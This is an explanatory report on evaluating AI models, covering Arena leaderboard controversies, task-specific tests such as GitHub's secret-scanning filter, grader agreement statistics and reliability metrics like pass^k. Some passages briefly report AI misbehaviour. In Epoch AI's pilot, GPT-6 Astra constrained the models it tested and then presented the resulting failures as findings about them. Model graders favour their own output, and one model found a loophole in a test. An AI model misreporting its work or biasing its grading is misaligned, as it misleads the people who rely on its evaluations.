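| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
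|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The model had improved at the kind of prompts people submit to Arena, but not at exam questions. LMArena replied that the experiment is not evidence about Arena itself, because no people voted. The audit's defence is that scores on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. That correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena's prompts, so the experiment is better evidence that such data can help than of how much a large company gains from it.

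One reason training on past Arena prompts can help is that visitors repeat questions somewhat more than Arena's reputation for fresh questions suggested. Of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### Models that disappear

A rating stops changing once a model leaves the site. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut 205 of the 243 models back to almost no contests, though its public code listed only 47 as retired. Open-weight models were slightly more likely to be cut back, at 88% compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

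Retiring old models can distort the ratings when visitors start asking for different things. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. To test the effect of such a shift, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 contests drew mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When all four models stayed to the end, the ratings reflected both tasks. When D left halfway, the ratings included B's wins over D but not the losses that would have followed, so B was rated too high and D too low.

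The simulation shows that a ranking can put models in the wrong order, but it uses invented win rates that are more extreme than most real ones. This finding also matters less to buyers than the others, because few people are choosing between a current model and one that Arena has retired.

### The rules that Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit the number of private variants (to three at a time, for example). They also asked it to remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose more fairly which models to show, and publish a complete list of removed models.

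Arena adopted the last of these and parts of the others. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) issued on 27 May, every company may test several variants. If a company tests more than ten at once, the released model's score is "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from June and, from July, all the votes behind the ranking, so that outsiders could recompute it. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants.

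The Llama 4 case led to a stricter rule. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow a company to put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release only if the company confirms in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

Arena never adopted the first recommendation. Companies still get the results of anonymous tests in private, and Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. The 2026 rules require at least 20% of contests to be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena used to promise to share all the votes but now promises only "a fraction of the data", which makes the ranking harder for outsiders to check.

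### Dishonest votes and careless ones

Anyone can vote on Arena without proving who they are, so a company's fans or employees could in principle vote for its models. The main protection is that Arena hides the models' names, so voters can't favour a model unless they recognise it. The LMArena rules of 2025 list others, including checks for automated traffic, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before new rankings appear so that staff can deal with problems. LMArena planned to add statistical tests and optional accounts, but gave no estimate of how many false votes get past these defences. The top ratings are so close that even a small number of false votes could change the order.

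The case of Llama 4 suggests that an easier way for a company to gain votes is to give honest voters the style they like. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, describes the experimental Maverick using bullet points, bold text and emoji to answer a question about the time. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of those, the winning answer had made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

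Surge AI's 52% figure deserves some suspicion, because the company profits if customers stop relying on free votes and it judged by its own standards. The graduate students who checked Arena contests for Chiang and colleagues disagreed with the voters much less often. The two checks used different votes from different periods, so the disagreement rate for today's models could be anywhere between them. Both results are consistent with Wu and Aji's experiments on deliberately flawed answers.

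### Yupp and Mechanical Turk

Yupp tried to build a business on the same kind of comparison. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, led by Chris Dixon of the venture firm a16z crypto. Users could put a question to several models at once for free and say which answer they preferred. In return they earned credits, with more for higher-quality feedback. They could spend the credits on more AI use or exchange them for money, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Yupp used their preferences to compile its own leaderboard. The company eventually offered 800 models, according to TechX24's *Yupp shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto's Chris Dixon* (2026), and had 1.3 million users, according to Failory's *Paid to use AI*.

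On 31 March 2026 the founders of Yupp.ai announced that they were closing it. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*, they wrote that they had not reached "a strong enough product-market fit", partly because models had improved so much in the preceding months. AIChief's *a16z backed Yupp.ai folds in under a year* quotes another reason from the chief executive, Pankaj Gupta: "The future is not just models but agentic systems." A person can compare two paragraphs in a minute, but can't easily compare two agents that have each spent an hour changing a database. Failory adds that AI companies were turning to people with doctorates and other specialists for feedback, and that most users would rather have one system that works than several answers to choose from.

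Yupp had plenty of votes but couldn't find enough customers for them. None of the reasons given for its failure is that its rankings were wrong, so the failure is evidence about the market for casual opinions and only weak evidence about their accuracy.

Amazon's decision to close Mechanical Turk to new users on 30 July 2026 doesn't affect Arena's rankings, because Arena's voters are unpaid visitors to its own site. Researchers have long used Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, to collect labels and judgements. A team without an account that wants to hire ordinary people to grade its system's answers will have to find them elsewhere.

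### Arena's growth

Arena grew quickly while its critics were writing. The research project became a company in spring 2025 and raised $100 million in May at a valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models*. In September 2025, five months after the audit, it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), from the financial news site HedgeCo.Net, investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $30 million, and at $3.1 billion by October, when its revenue had passed $100 million.

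Voting also grew. LMArena reported just over 3 million votes in spring 2025. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. Scandal does not appear to have driven people away from the site.

Revenue is a less direct measure of trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to their models. An AI developer may buy this analysis to learn what its own users will like, even if it thinks the public ranking is a poor guide to quality. Constantin also reports that customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, so the income could fall as fast as it rose. Arena also now ranks the models of companies that pay it. Angelopoulos said in an interview, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's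 $1.7B Vision*, that a company can't pay to put a model on the public leaderboard or to take one off.

AI companies still seem to want an Arena rating when they launch a model. Arena's April 2026 rules allow a company's score to appear on the leaderboard at launch, provided the company publicly promises general access within two weeks. Arena would probably not need this procedure if nobody cared about launch-day scores. A count of the 2026 announcements that quote an Arena rating would be better evidence.

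Arena has also been adding measures that don't depend on which answer people prefer. Its agent ranking includes how often agents complete a task and how often they make things up. In October it released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in actual use. In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether models object to questions based on nonsensical premises. Across more than 80 models, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%.

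### A decline in trust

The available evidence shows that Arena's rankings lost trust even as use of the site grew many times over. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI buyers on whether they believe the rankings, so this evidence consists of published criticism and Arena's response to it: labels for scores that might be inflated, written confirmation that a tested model is the real one, and new measures alongside the votes. Arena prospered as a business, while Yupp closed, which its founders blamed on the market rather than the quality of the votes.

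The loss of trust is also narrower than the harshest critics suggest. LMArena itself estimates that choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants adds about 11 points, which can reorder the top of the table but can't lift a poor model into it. The Llama 4 case is more serious for buyers, because the rating belonged to a model that nobody could download. Arena's written confirmation addresses that substitution, but a business still has to test the system it builds around the model.

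## Building a test for one task and grading the answers

A business that tests its own system has to collect the questions, decide what counts as a right answer and grade the responses, work that a benchmark's makers would otherwise have done. The result is a task-specific evaluation, a test built from the inputs and success criteria of one intended use. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the company built one for its secret scanning service, which searches code for passwords, keys and tokens that developers have published by accident. The service raises an alert for anything that looks like a credential, including harmless strings such as a made-up key in an example. GitHub wanted a language model to read the surrounding code and remove the false alerts.

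### Deciding which mistakes matter

A model that filters alerts can leave a false alert in place, which wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, or remove a true one, which leaves a working key where a thief could find it. Engineers measure the first error with precision, the share of the remaining alerts that are real, and the second with recall, the share of real credentials that still get an alert.

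Suppose the service raises 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are real. A filter removes 380 of the 400 false alerts and 12 of the real ones. Precision rises from 60% to 97%, and recall falls only from 100% to 98%, but the filter has hidden alerts for 12 exposed keys.

GitHub wanted to cut false alerts, but it decided in advance how far recall could fall and rejected any version whose recall fell further, however good its precision. It set separate limits for speed, cost, reliability and compatibility with the rest of the service. Among the versions that met every limit, it chose the one that removed the most false alerts.

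The furniture retailer could set its release threshold in the same way. It might require a system to handle 95% of ordinary requests correctly and to send no more than one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person. If it combined the two into a single score, better answers about delivery dates could offset misdirected refunds. It should choose the numbers before it sees any results, because a team that has spent three months on a system is likely to decide that 93% is good enough.

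### Collecting cases that look like the work

The simplest source of realistic inputs is a random sample of the system's logs or, before launch, of the requests that staff have been answering. The sample should be random because people who pick cases from memory tend to pick unusual ones.

Records usually show how each case ended, but that outcome may not be the right answer to grade against. GitHub knew which alerts developers had closed, but a developer may close an alert after replacing the credential, after deciding to accept the risk, or because the alert was holding up other work. The credential was real in all of these cases, so an answer key that counted every closed alert as false would have given a model credit for hiding real credentials. GitHub advises finding out how each label came about and reviewing the important or ambiguous groups by hand. The retailer's past refunds would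 pose the same problem, since a clerk may have paid one only to end an argument.

The test also has to keep each case in its original context. GitHub gives a simplified example with three lines of code. The first stores a sample value under the name "example_token", the second fetches a real key from elsewhere, and the third contains the string that the model is supposed to assess. The model may assess the sample value instead, because its name sounds more like a secret, and give a plausible explanation of the wrong string. A test with only one suspicious string per example would miss this error. GitHub therefore kept the surrounding code in its test, along with the formatting, input limits and software that the production system used.

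A random sample contains few examples of rare problems. To cover them, GitHub checked the labels in public datasets against its own definitions and adapted the data. It also wrote artificial cases, based on failures it had seen, that contained placeholders or test code or lacked context. It used both only to supplement the random sample. Testing a model on a list of key-like strings can show whether it recognises common formats, but the results are little evidence of how it will classify a string inside a real program.

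Rare and ordinary cases also need separate scores. Suppose the retailer tests a system on 400 ordinary requests and 100 fraudulent ones, although fraud makes up only 1% of its traffic. The system gets 97% of the ordinary requests right and 60% of the fraudulent ones. Its total is 448 out of 500, or 89.6%, which understates how well it would do on real traffic. Weighting the two groups by their real frequency gives 96.6%, which is a fair average but doesn't show that four in ten fraud attempts succeed.

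### Turning failures into criteria

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents suggests that 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures are enough to start. Somebody then has to read the answers. GitHub's team read samples of false alarms and missed credentials, and asked whether each error came from the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label.

The repair depended on the cause of the error. If the model assessed the wrong string, the team changed how the prompt or input presented the right one. If evidence was missing, the team changed which code the model received, and if the label was wrong, it corrected the test. A recurring ambiguity could mean that the company needed a clearer policy. Reading dozens or hundreds of examples by hand is slow, but GitHub thinks it often saves time overall, because a team that knows the pattern can make one targeted change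 and measure whether it worked.

The patterns also supply the criteria for grading. Two graders will nearly always give the same answer to "Does the reply give the refund amount shown in the order record?", whereas "Is the reply helpful?" leaves them to choose their own standard. A pass-or-fail question records less detail than a mark out of five, but graders can differ on whether a reply deserves a three or a four, and the retailer has to decide whether to send it either way.

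When a task is graded on several criteria, the result depends heavily on how one combines them. Artificial Analysis (2026) built AA-Briefcase to imitate long office projects. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, each project takes weeks and involves thousands of files, such as emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria, yet it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

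Arithmetic explains part of the gap between the two ways of counting. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. Which figure matters depends on how the work will be used. A draft that meets most of the criteria is useful to a colleague who was going to revise it anyway, but a client who finds one wrong number in a report may stop trusting the rest. The retailer could mark a few criteria as essential, such as never paying a refund to anyone but the buyer, and fail any answer that doesn't meet all of them.

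### Running the test after every change

GitHub treated its test like an integration test, which checks whether the parts of a program still work together. The team reran it after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the input or the surrounding software, and recorded the exact versions each time. It also changed only one major thing at a time. In GitHub's invented example, the original system has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.78. A new prompt changes these to 0.75 and 0.77, while a new model with the old prompt changes them to 0.74 and 0.80. A team that changed both at once would not have known that the new prompt slightly lowered recall.

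Testing new models regularly can also show when a prompt can be simplified. Engineers often respond to errors by adding instructions to the prompt, and some of those instructions only make up for the weaknesses of an old model. GitHub points out that a stronger model may do better with a simple prompt than an older model does with a heavily tuned prompt.

The final version removed 95% of the false positives in GitHub's test set while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub doesn't publish the limit or the size of the test set, so outsiders can't tell how many real credentials the filter would hide. The team reached this figure by repeatedly testing the system, studying its errors and making changes, which partly fits the system to the examples in the test. The figure is therefore probably somewhat better than the system would achieve on new code. The usual protection is to set some cases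 aside until the final check. GitHub took the result as a reason to begin experiments with real users.

After release, the team should add each new kind of failure to the test, so that if a later version brings the problem back, the team finds it before customers do. If the retailer adds only failures, though, its test will gradually become harder than its traffic, and the score will fall even if the system hasn't changed. To avoid this, it can keep the old failures in a separate group and draw a fresh random sample of ordinary requests from time to time.

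### What such tests find

Epoch AI has built a test from its own research staff's work, roughly as the retailer would for its service desk. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing AI on them, and retesting as models improve. Epoch AI later expanded this into a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade each result by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean that they could hand the task over to AI.

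*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 65%. In November, Hong tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two were close in general rankings, with matching scores on Epoch AI's own index and a three-point gap on Artificial Analysis's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). On Epoch AI's work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

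A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the job, because Hong and colleagues think that models may be meeting the easier criteria. Every one of the results would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, drew a chart with far too much in it. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

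These numbers come from one research organisation, and another employer could find a smaller or reversed gap between the two models. The average also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, tried to do the same for several businesses at once. They asked seven companies that use AI agents in their core business what they needed from the agents. They turned those needs into tasks that a computer can run and grade, and revised the tasks with the companies' experts. The companies' requests were often loosely worded and depended on information scattered across PDFs, spreadsheets and images. Benchmark-makers usually tidy up such problems, but Lu and colleagues kept them. The final set has 94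 tasks in six occupational fields.

They tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, so the choice of product alone made a difference of 11 points. Results also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Newer models have replaced all six, so the absolute scores are out of date, and with about 16 tasks per field, the differences between fields are rough. Still, a business buying an agent for its human resources department would have learned more from the 30.0 than from the overall score.

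Few companies seem to do this kind of work thoroughly. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 businesses that make AI products and found that 25.9% had no explicit criteria for evaluating them. In 70.4%, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. The sample is small, but AI is these companies' main business, so the retailer is unlikely to be better prepared.

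### Programs, experts and models as graders

A program is the best grader for anything it can check exactly, such as whether a refund amount matches the order record or whether code passes a set of tests. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. But it can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form, as in the airline test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole, and it can't assess whether a letter of apology sounds sincere. Mistakes in its answer key also lead to wrong grades.

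Experts can judge almost any kind of work if they have enough time. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and people compare each result with a paid professional's work. No program could have made these judgements. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%, though some of the increase may come from a better harness. Expert grading is slow, however. At five minutes each, 20,000 customer conversations would take an expert almost 1,700 hours.

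A model grader receives the customer's request, the system's answer and the written criteria, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It can mark all 20,000 conversations overnight. *AlphaEval* grades its tasks automatically, using programs and model graders that apply criteria experts helped develop. Many real tasks need more than one kind of grader. For a refund, a program can check the payment, a model can check whether the letter explains the payment properly, and an expert can handle disputes.

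GitHub recommends using a model grader mainly to decide which cases people should review. The grader handles clear, low-risk cases by itself. People review the cases where it is unsure, where it disagrees with the label, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also check a sample of the cases where it was confident. This check is important because a grader can agree with the system it is grading for the wrong reason, and nobody would otherwise look at those cases again.

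### How closely graders agree

Before relying on a model grader, the retailer would want to compare its verdicts with an expert's. The percentage of matching verdicts can be very misleading when most answers are good. If 90% of replies are acceptable, a grader that passes everything matches the expert's verdicts 90% of the time but misses every failure.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

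κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each grader gave verdicts at random but kept its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Suppose the expert and the model grader each fail 10% of replies and agree on 91% of them. By chance they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. This describes the grader better than the 91% agreement does, because the grader failed only 55% of the replies that the expert failed.

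Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. Suppose a grader flags 80% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of acceptable answers (its specificity). If 10% of answers are failures, its kappa against a perfect expert is 0.68. If only 0.5% are failures, its kappa is 0.13, although the grader hasn't changed. A team should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well.

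Disagreement between graders also limits how much a longer test can help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the model, the test questions, the graders and their interactions. In a simplified version, the typical error of an average score is

√(s²/n + d²/k)

where s is how much results vary from case to case, n is the number of cases, d is how much a single grader's average tends to differ from the average of all graders, and k is the number of graders, each of whom marks every case. For a system with a pass rate of about 90%, s is about 30 points. If d is 3 points, one grader marking 400 cases gives an error of about 3.4 points. Quadrupling the number of cases only reduces this to 3.1, while adding two more graders to the original 400 reduces it to 2.3.

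Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Three copies of the same model with the same prompt will mostly make the same mistakes.

### The biases of model graders

Some of a model grader's errors are consistently in the same direction. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Measures of consistency can't detect it because the repeated readings agree with each other. Finding it requires comparing the grader's scores with a careful expert's.

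The 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* also looked for biases. When GPT-4 judged two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and when its verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. The paper also tested answers padded with reworded copies of items in a list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those models are long gone, but Arena found in 2026 that its human voters favoured the answer on the left, which suggests that order can influence people too.

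Models are still biased towards their own work. In the research tasks of Epoch AI's November 2026 study, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a serious problem for a company that uses the same model to write and grade its answers. It could also affect a company that is choosing between two models and uses one of them as the judge.

A team can partly correct for these biases by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same, or by asking pass-or-fail questions about one answer at a time. Neither method removes a preference for long or familiar answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tried a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The panel matched human judgement better than GPT-4 alone, showed less favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much. But if all three models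 favour confident prose, the panel will too, and *Style Outweighs Substance* suggests that this kind of preference is widespread.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the overall failure rate without finding the individual errors. Let π be the true failure rate. The grader flags real failures at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and acceptable answers at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

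flagged rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of the retailer's conversations as failures. The estimated true failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. The raw 10% is too high because the grader misses some failures but wrongly flags a larger number of good answers.

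The effect is far stronger when failures are rare. If the system fails in 0.5% of 20,000 conversations, there are 100 failures. The grader finds 80 of them but also flags 5% of the 19,900 good conversations, or 995, so 93% of its 1,075 flags are false. The dashboard then shows a failure rate of 5.4%, more than ten times the real one, and staff have to read about 13 flagged conversations for each failure they find.

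The formula would still give the correct failure rate here, 0.5%, but only if the team knew the grader's specificity almost exactly. If the specificity were 96% and the team assumed 95%, the grader would flag about 4.4% of conversations and the formula would produce a negative failure rate. An expert has to label roughly 1,800 acceptable answers to measure a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point. If the grader flagged 10% of conversations, the same one-point error would change the estimated failure rate by about 1.2 points, which most businesses could accept.

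The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on everything it marks. Suppose a retailer compares two systems that both fail 10% of the time. The grader catches 80% of the first system's failures but only 60% of the second's, because the grader and the second system come from the same family of models and the grader more readily accepts that system's wrong answers. It also wrongly flags 5% of each system's good answers, so in total it flags 12.5% of the first system's answers and 10.5% of the second's. If the retailer applies the 80% figure to both, the corrected failure rates are 10% and 7.3%, and the false difference grows from 2 to 2.7 percentage points. The team has to measure the grader's accuracy separately for each system, and again whenever a new version might fail in new ways.

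### Combining a few expert labels with many machine ones

A team can also correct the grader's total without estimating sensitivity and specificity. An expert labels a random sample of the conversations the grader has already marked, and the team uses the differences between the expert's labels and the grader's to adjust the total. Arena's Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

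The estimate is

h + w × (G − g)

where h is the share of the sample that the expert fails, g is the share of the same sample that the grader flags, G is the share that it flags in the whole collection, and w is a weight. In the original method w is 1, which amounts to taking the grader's overall rate and adding the average difference between the expert and the grader.

Suppose the grader flags 10% of 20,000 conversations. An expert reads a random 500 of them and fails 39, or 7.8%. The grader flags 56 of the same 500, or 11.2%. Because the grader flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole collection, the expert's 7.8% is probably a little high. With a weight of 1, the corrected estimate is 7.8 + (10 − 11.2), or 6.6%.

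How much the method helps depends on the grader. With 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a true failure rate of 6.7%, a weight of 1 hardly improves on the expert's sample alone, and the typical error is about 1.1 points in both cases. A later version of the method chooses the weight that minimizes the error. Here, a weight of about 0.5 gives an estimate of 7.2% and reduces the error to 0.9 points, as if the expert had read 800 conversations instead of 500. With a grader that had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the same 500 labels would give an estimate as precise as about 2,400 expert labels alone.

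A poor grader can do little harm with this method. If its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the best weight is close to zero and the team is left with the expert's own figure. But the expert's sample has to be random. If the expert reads only the conversations that customers complained about, the correction will apply to complaints and not to ordinary traffic.

Random sampling works badly for very rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a sample of 500 contains two or three failures on average. An expert can find more by reading mostly flagged conversations, and the team can then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Failures the grader missed are still hard to find. In the example, there are 20 among almost 19,000 unflagged conversations, so an expert would have to read about 950 of those to find one. To catch refunds sent to the wrong person, the retailer would do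 better to write a program that compares the recipient with the buyer.

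## Measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of errors

Harbour always fails on gift-card requests and Quill fails at random, but a test that runs each case once gives them the same score. Running each case several times shows the difference. Researchers usually report repeated runs as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a test.

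### Running the same task again

Two agents can each succeed in 80% of attempts but differ in consistency. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. If the second agent's attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2⁸, or nearly 100%.

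| Agent | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 80% of tasks every time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | nearly 100% | 17% |

Which measure matters depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer with good automatic checks can let an agent try eight times and keep an attempt that passes, so pass@8 is the relevant measure and the second agent is better. A customer asking for a refund gets one attempt. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write code for business software, leaves out pass@k because eventual success after many retries is not what its intended users need. With either agent, 80% of the furniture retailer's customers get the right answer, while pass^8 measures the chance that eight customers with the same request all get it.

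A team usually has only a few runs per task. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successful runs, so its estimated pass^2 is 60% and its estimated pass^5 is zero.

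Raising the overall success rate to the power k is quicker but can be badly wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this shortcut assumes independent runs. It also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the 2024 customer-service test that introduced pass^k, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight. The shortcut would have predicted 2%. GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

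*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the success rate on one attempt to separate consistency from capability. With eight attempts, the first agent in the table scores 1 and the second 0.21. The score still depends partly on capability, since an agent with the same kind of randomness as the second but a 95% chance of success on every task would score 0.70.

### Why results vary

The gap between the two measures is still large for newer agents. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of an agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a set of tasks that people do on an ordinary desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so on roughly 42% it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same instructions.

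One likely cause of inconsistency is that language models normally choose each word partly by chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned this randomness off in three smaller models. The share of tasks solved on all three attempts (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. Each model still solved noticeably more tasks on a single attempt than on all three attempts. Making a model follow the same written plan each time did not reliably help either.

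Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to specify what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Kimi gained much more when it could retry up to five times. Its pass^3 was 50% when it learned only that it had failed, and 63% when a simulated user explained what was wrong. A business can't copy this experiment exactly, because the clarifications came from the program that scored the tasks. But some inconsistency arises because an agent interprets an ambiguous request differently each time, and a business can reduce it by writing clearer instructions or letting the agent ask questions.

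### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure more than repeated success. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial control systems, and found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes when conditions change (robustness), gives warning when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety). They turned these into twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

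| Group | Metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
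| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
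| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, among tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
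| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

#### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, whether or not that result is right. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent always or never solves therefore scores 1, one that it solves 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online table of results, shows that agents can be about equally consistent despite very different accuracy. The least accurate of its 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of attempts and scored 0.80, while another succeeded on 79.1% and scored 0.81.

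The formula for this metric was wrong in the study's first version. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. The formula included a correction that statisticians use to estimate the variance of a large population from a small sample. With pass-or-fail results, the correction pushed the variance above the maximum the formula allowed for, so the score fell below zero and was rounded up to zero. Readers outside the project found the mistake, and the version published at ICML 2026 uses a new formula. Outcome-consistency figures quoted from the earlier preprint are therefore too low.

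The new formula has a smaller bias in the other direction. With K runs, the average score for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

where p is now the true chance of success. A coin-flipping agent deserves 0, but since five runs can never split evenly, it averages 0.2. An agent with an 80% chance on every task averages 0.49 instead of 0.36. To undo the bias for five runs, multiply the average score by five, subtract one and divide by four. A score of 0.83 then becomes 0.79.

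The metrics for actions matter most to people who check an agent's work. A coding agent may edit the same files and run the same tests each time but in a different order, which makes its changes harder to review and undo. Resource consistency matters for budgets. Rabanser and colleagues give an invented example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

#### Robustness

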